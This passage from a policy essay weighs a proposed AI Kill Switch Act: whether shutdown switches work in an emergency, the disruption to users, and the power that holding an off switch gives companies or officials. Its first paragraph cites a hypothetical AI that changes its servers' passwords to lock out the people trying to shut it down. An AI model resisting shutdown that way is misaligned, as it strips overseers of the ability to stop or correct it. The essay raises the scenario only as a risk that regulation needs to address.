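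A company might also find in an emergency that its switch did not work. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, which would make the authority to shut it down useless. The Act would require companies to stay able to shut their systems down, but it does not mention regular drills, and its audits come only after an order. Homeland Security could, and probably should, add drills when it writes the detailed rules.

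The most ordinary objection to switching off a model is that it disrupts the people who use it. There was some evidence for this in June, when people who had come to rely on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost them without warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act would have Homeland Security consider milder measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The last would help where the earlier version could do the work. For example, a hospital that used the withdrawn model to plan its night shifts could probably manage for a week with the old one.

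### Concentrated power

As more people depend on a few AI models, anyone who can switch those models off gains power. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the Pentagon would have had the right to simply refuse to do business with Anthropic. He argues that an army can't let a private company hold a kill switch on technology its operations rely on. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, if he decided a war lacked Congress's approval. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police. Even if that estimate is far too high, his argument applies to any company whose model a country could not go a month without.

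Government officials who could withdraw any AI model on vague grounds would have power over every developer, and over every business and newspaper that used a model. They might also influence what a model wants. The owner of a robot that would rather photograph birds than trim the hedge could change what it did by threatening to switch it off, but not what it wanted. A developer that wants its model back on sale, however, can retrain it, so a threat against the company can end up changing the model's goals.

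According to Sacks, the government originally demanded in June that Anthropic fix Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. Few people would object to that demand if the safeguards were failing. But the same government had already punished Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance, and an official with an off switch could refuse to turn the model back on until Anthropic allowed it. The AI Kill Switch Act offers only limited protection against this. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Act's list of what an order "may include" is not exhaustive, so officials might claim the right to demand changes to the model itself. Congress could fix this by allowing emergency orders to stop or restrict a model but not to dictate what it should do when it comes back.
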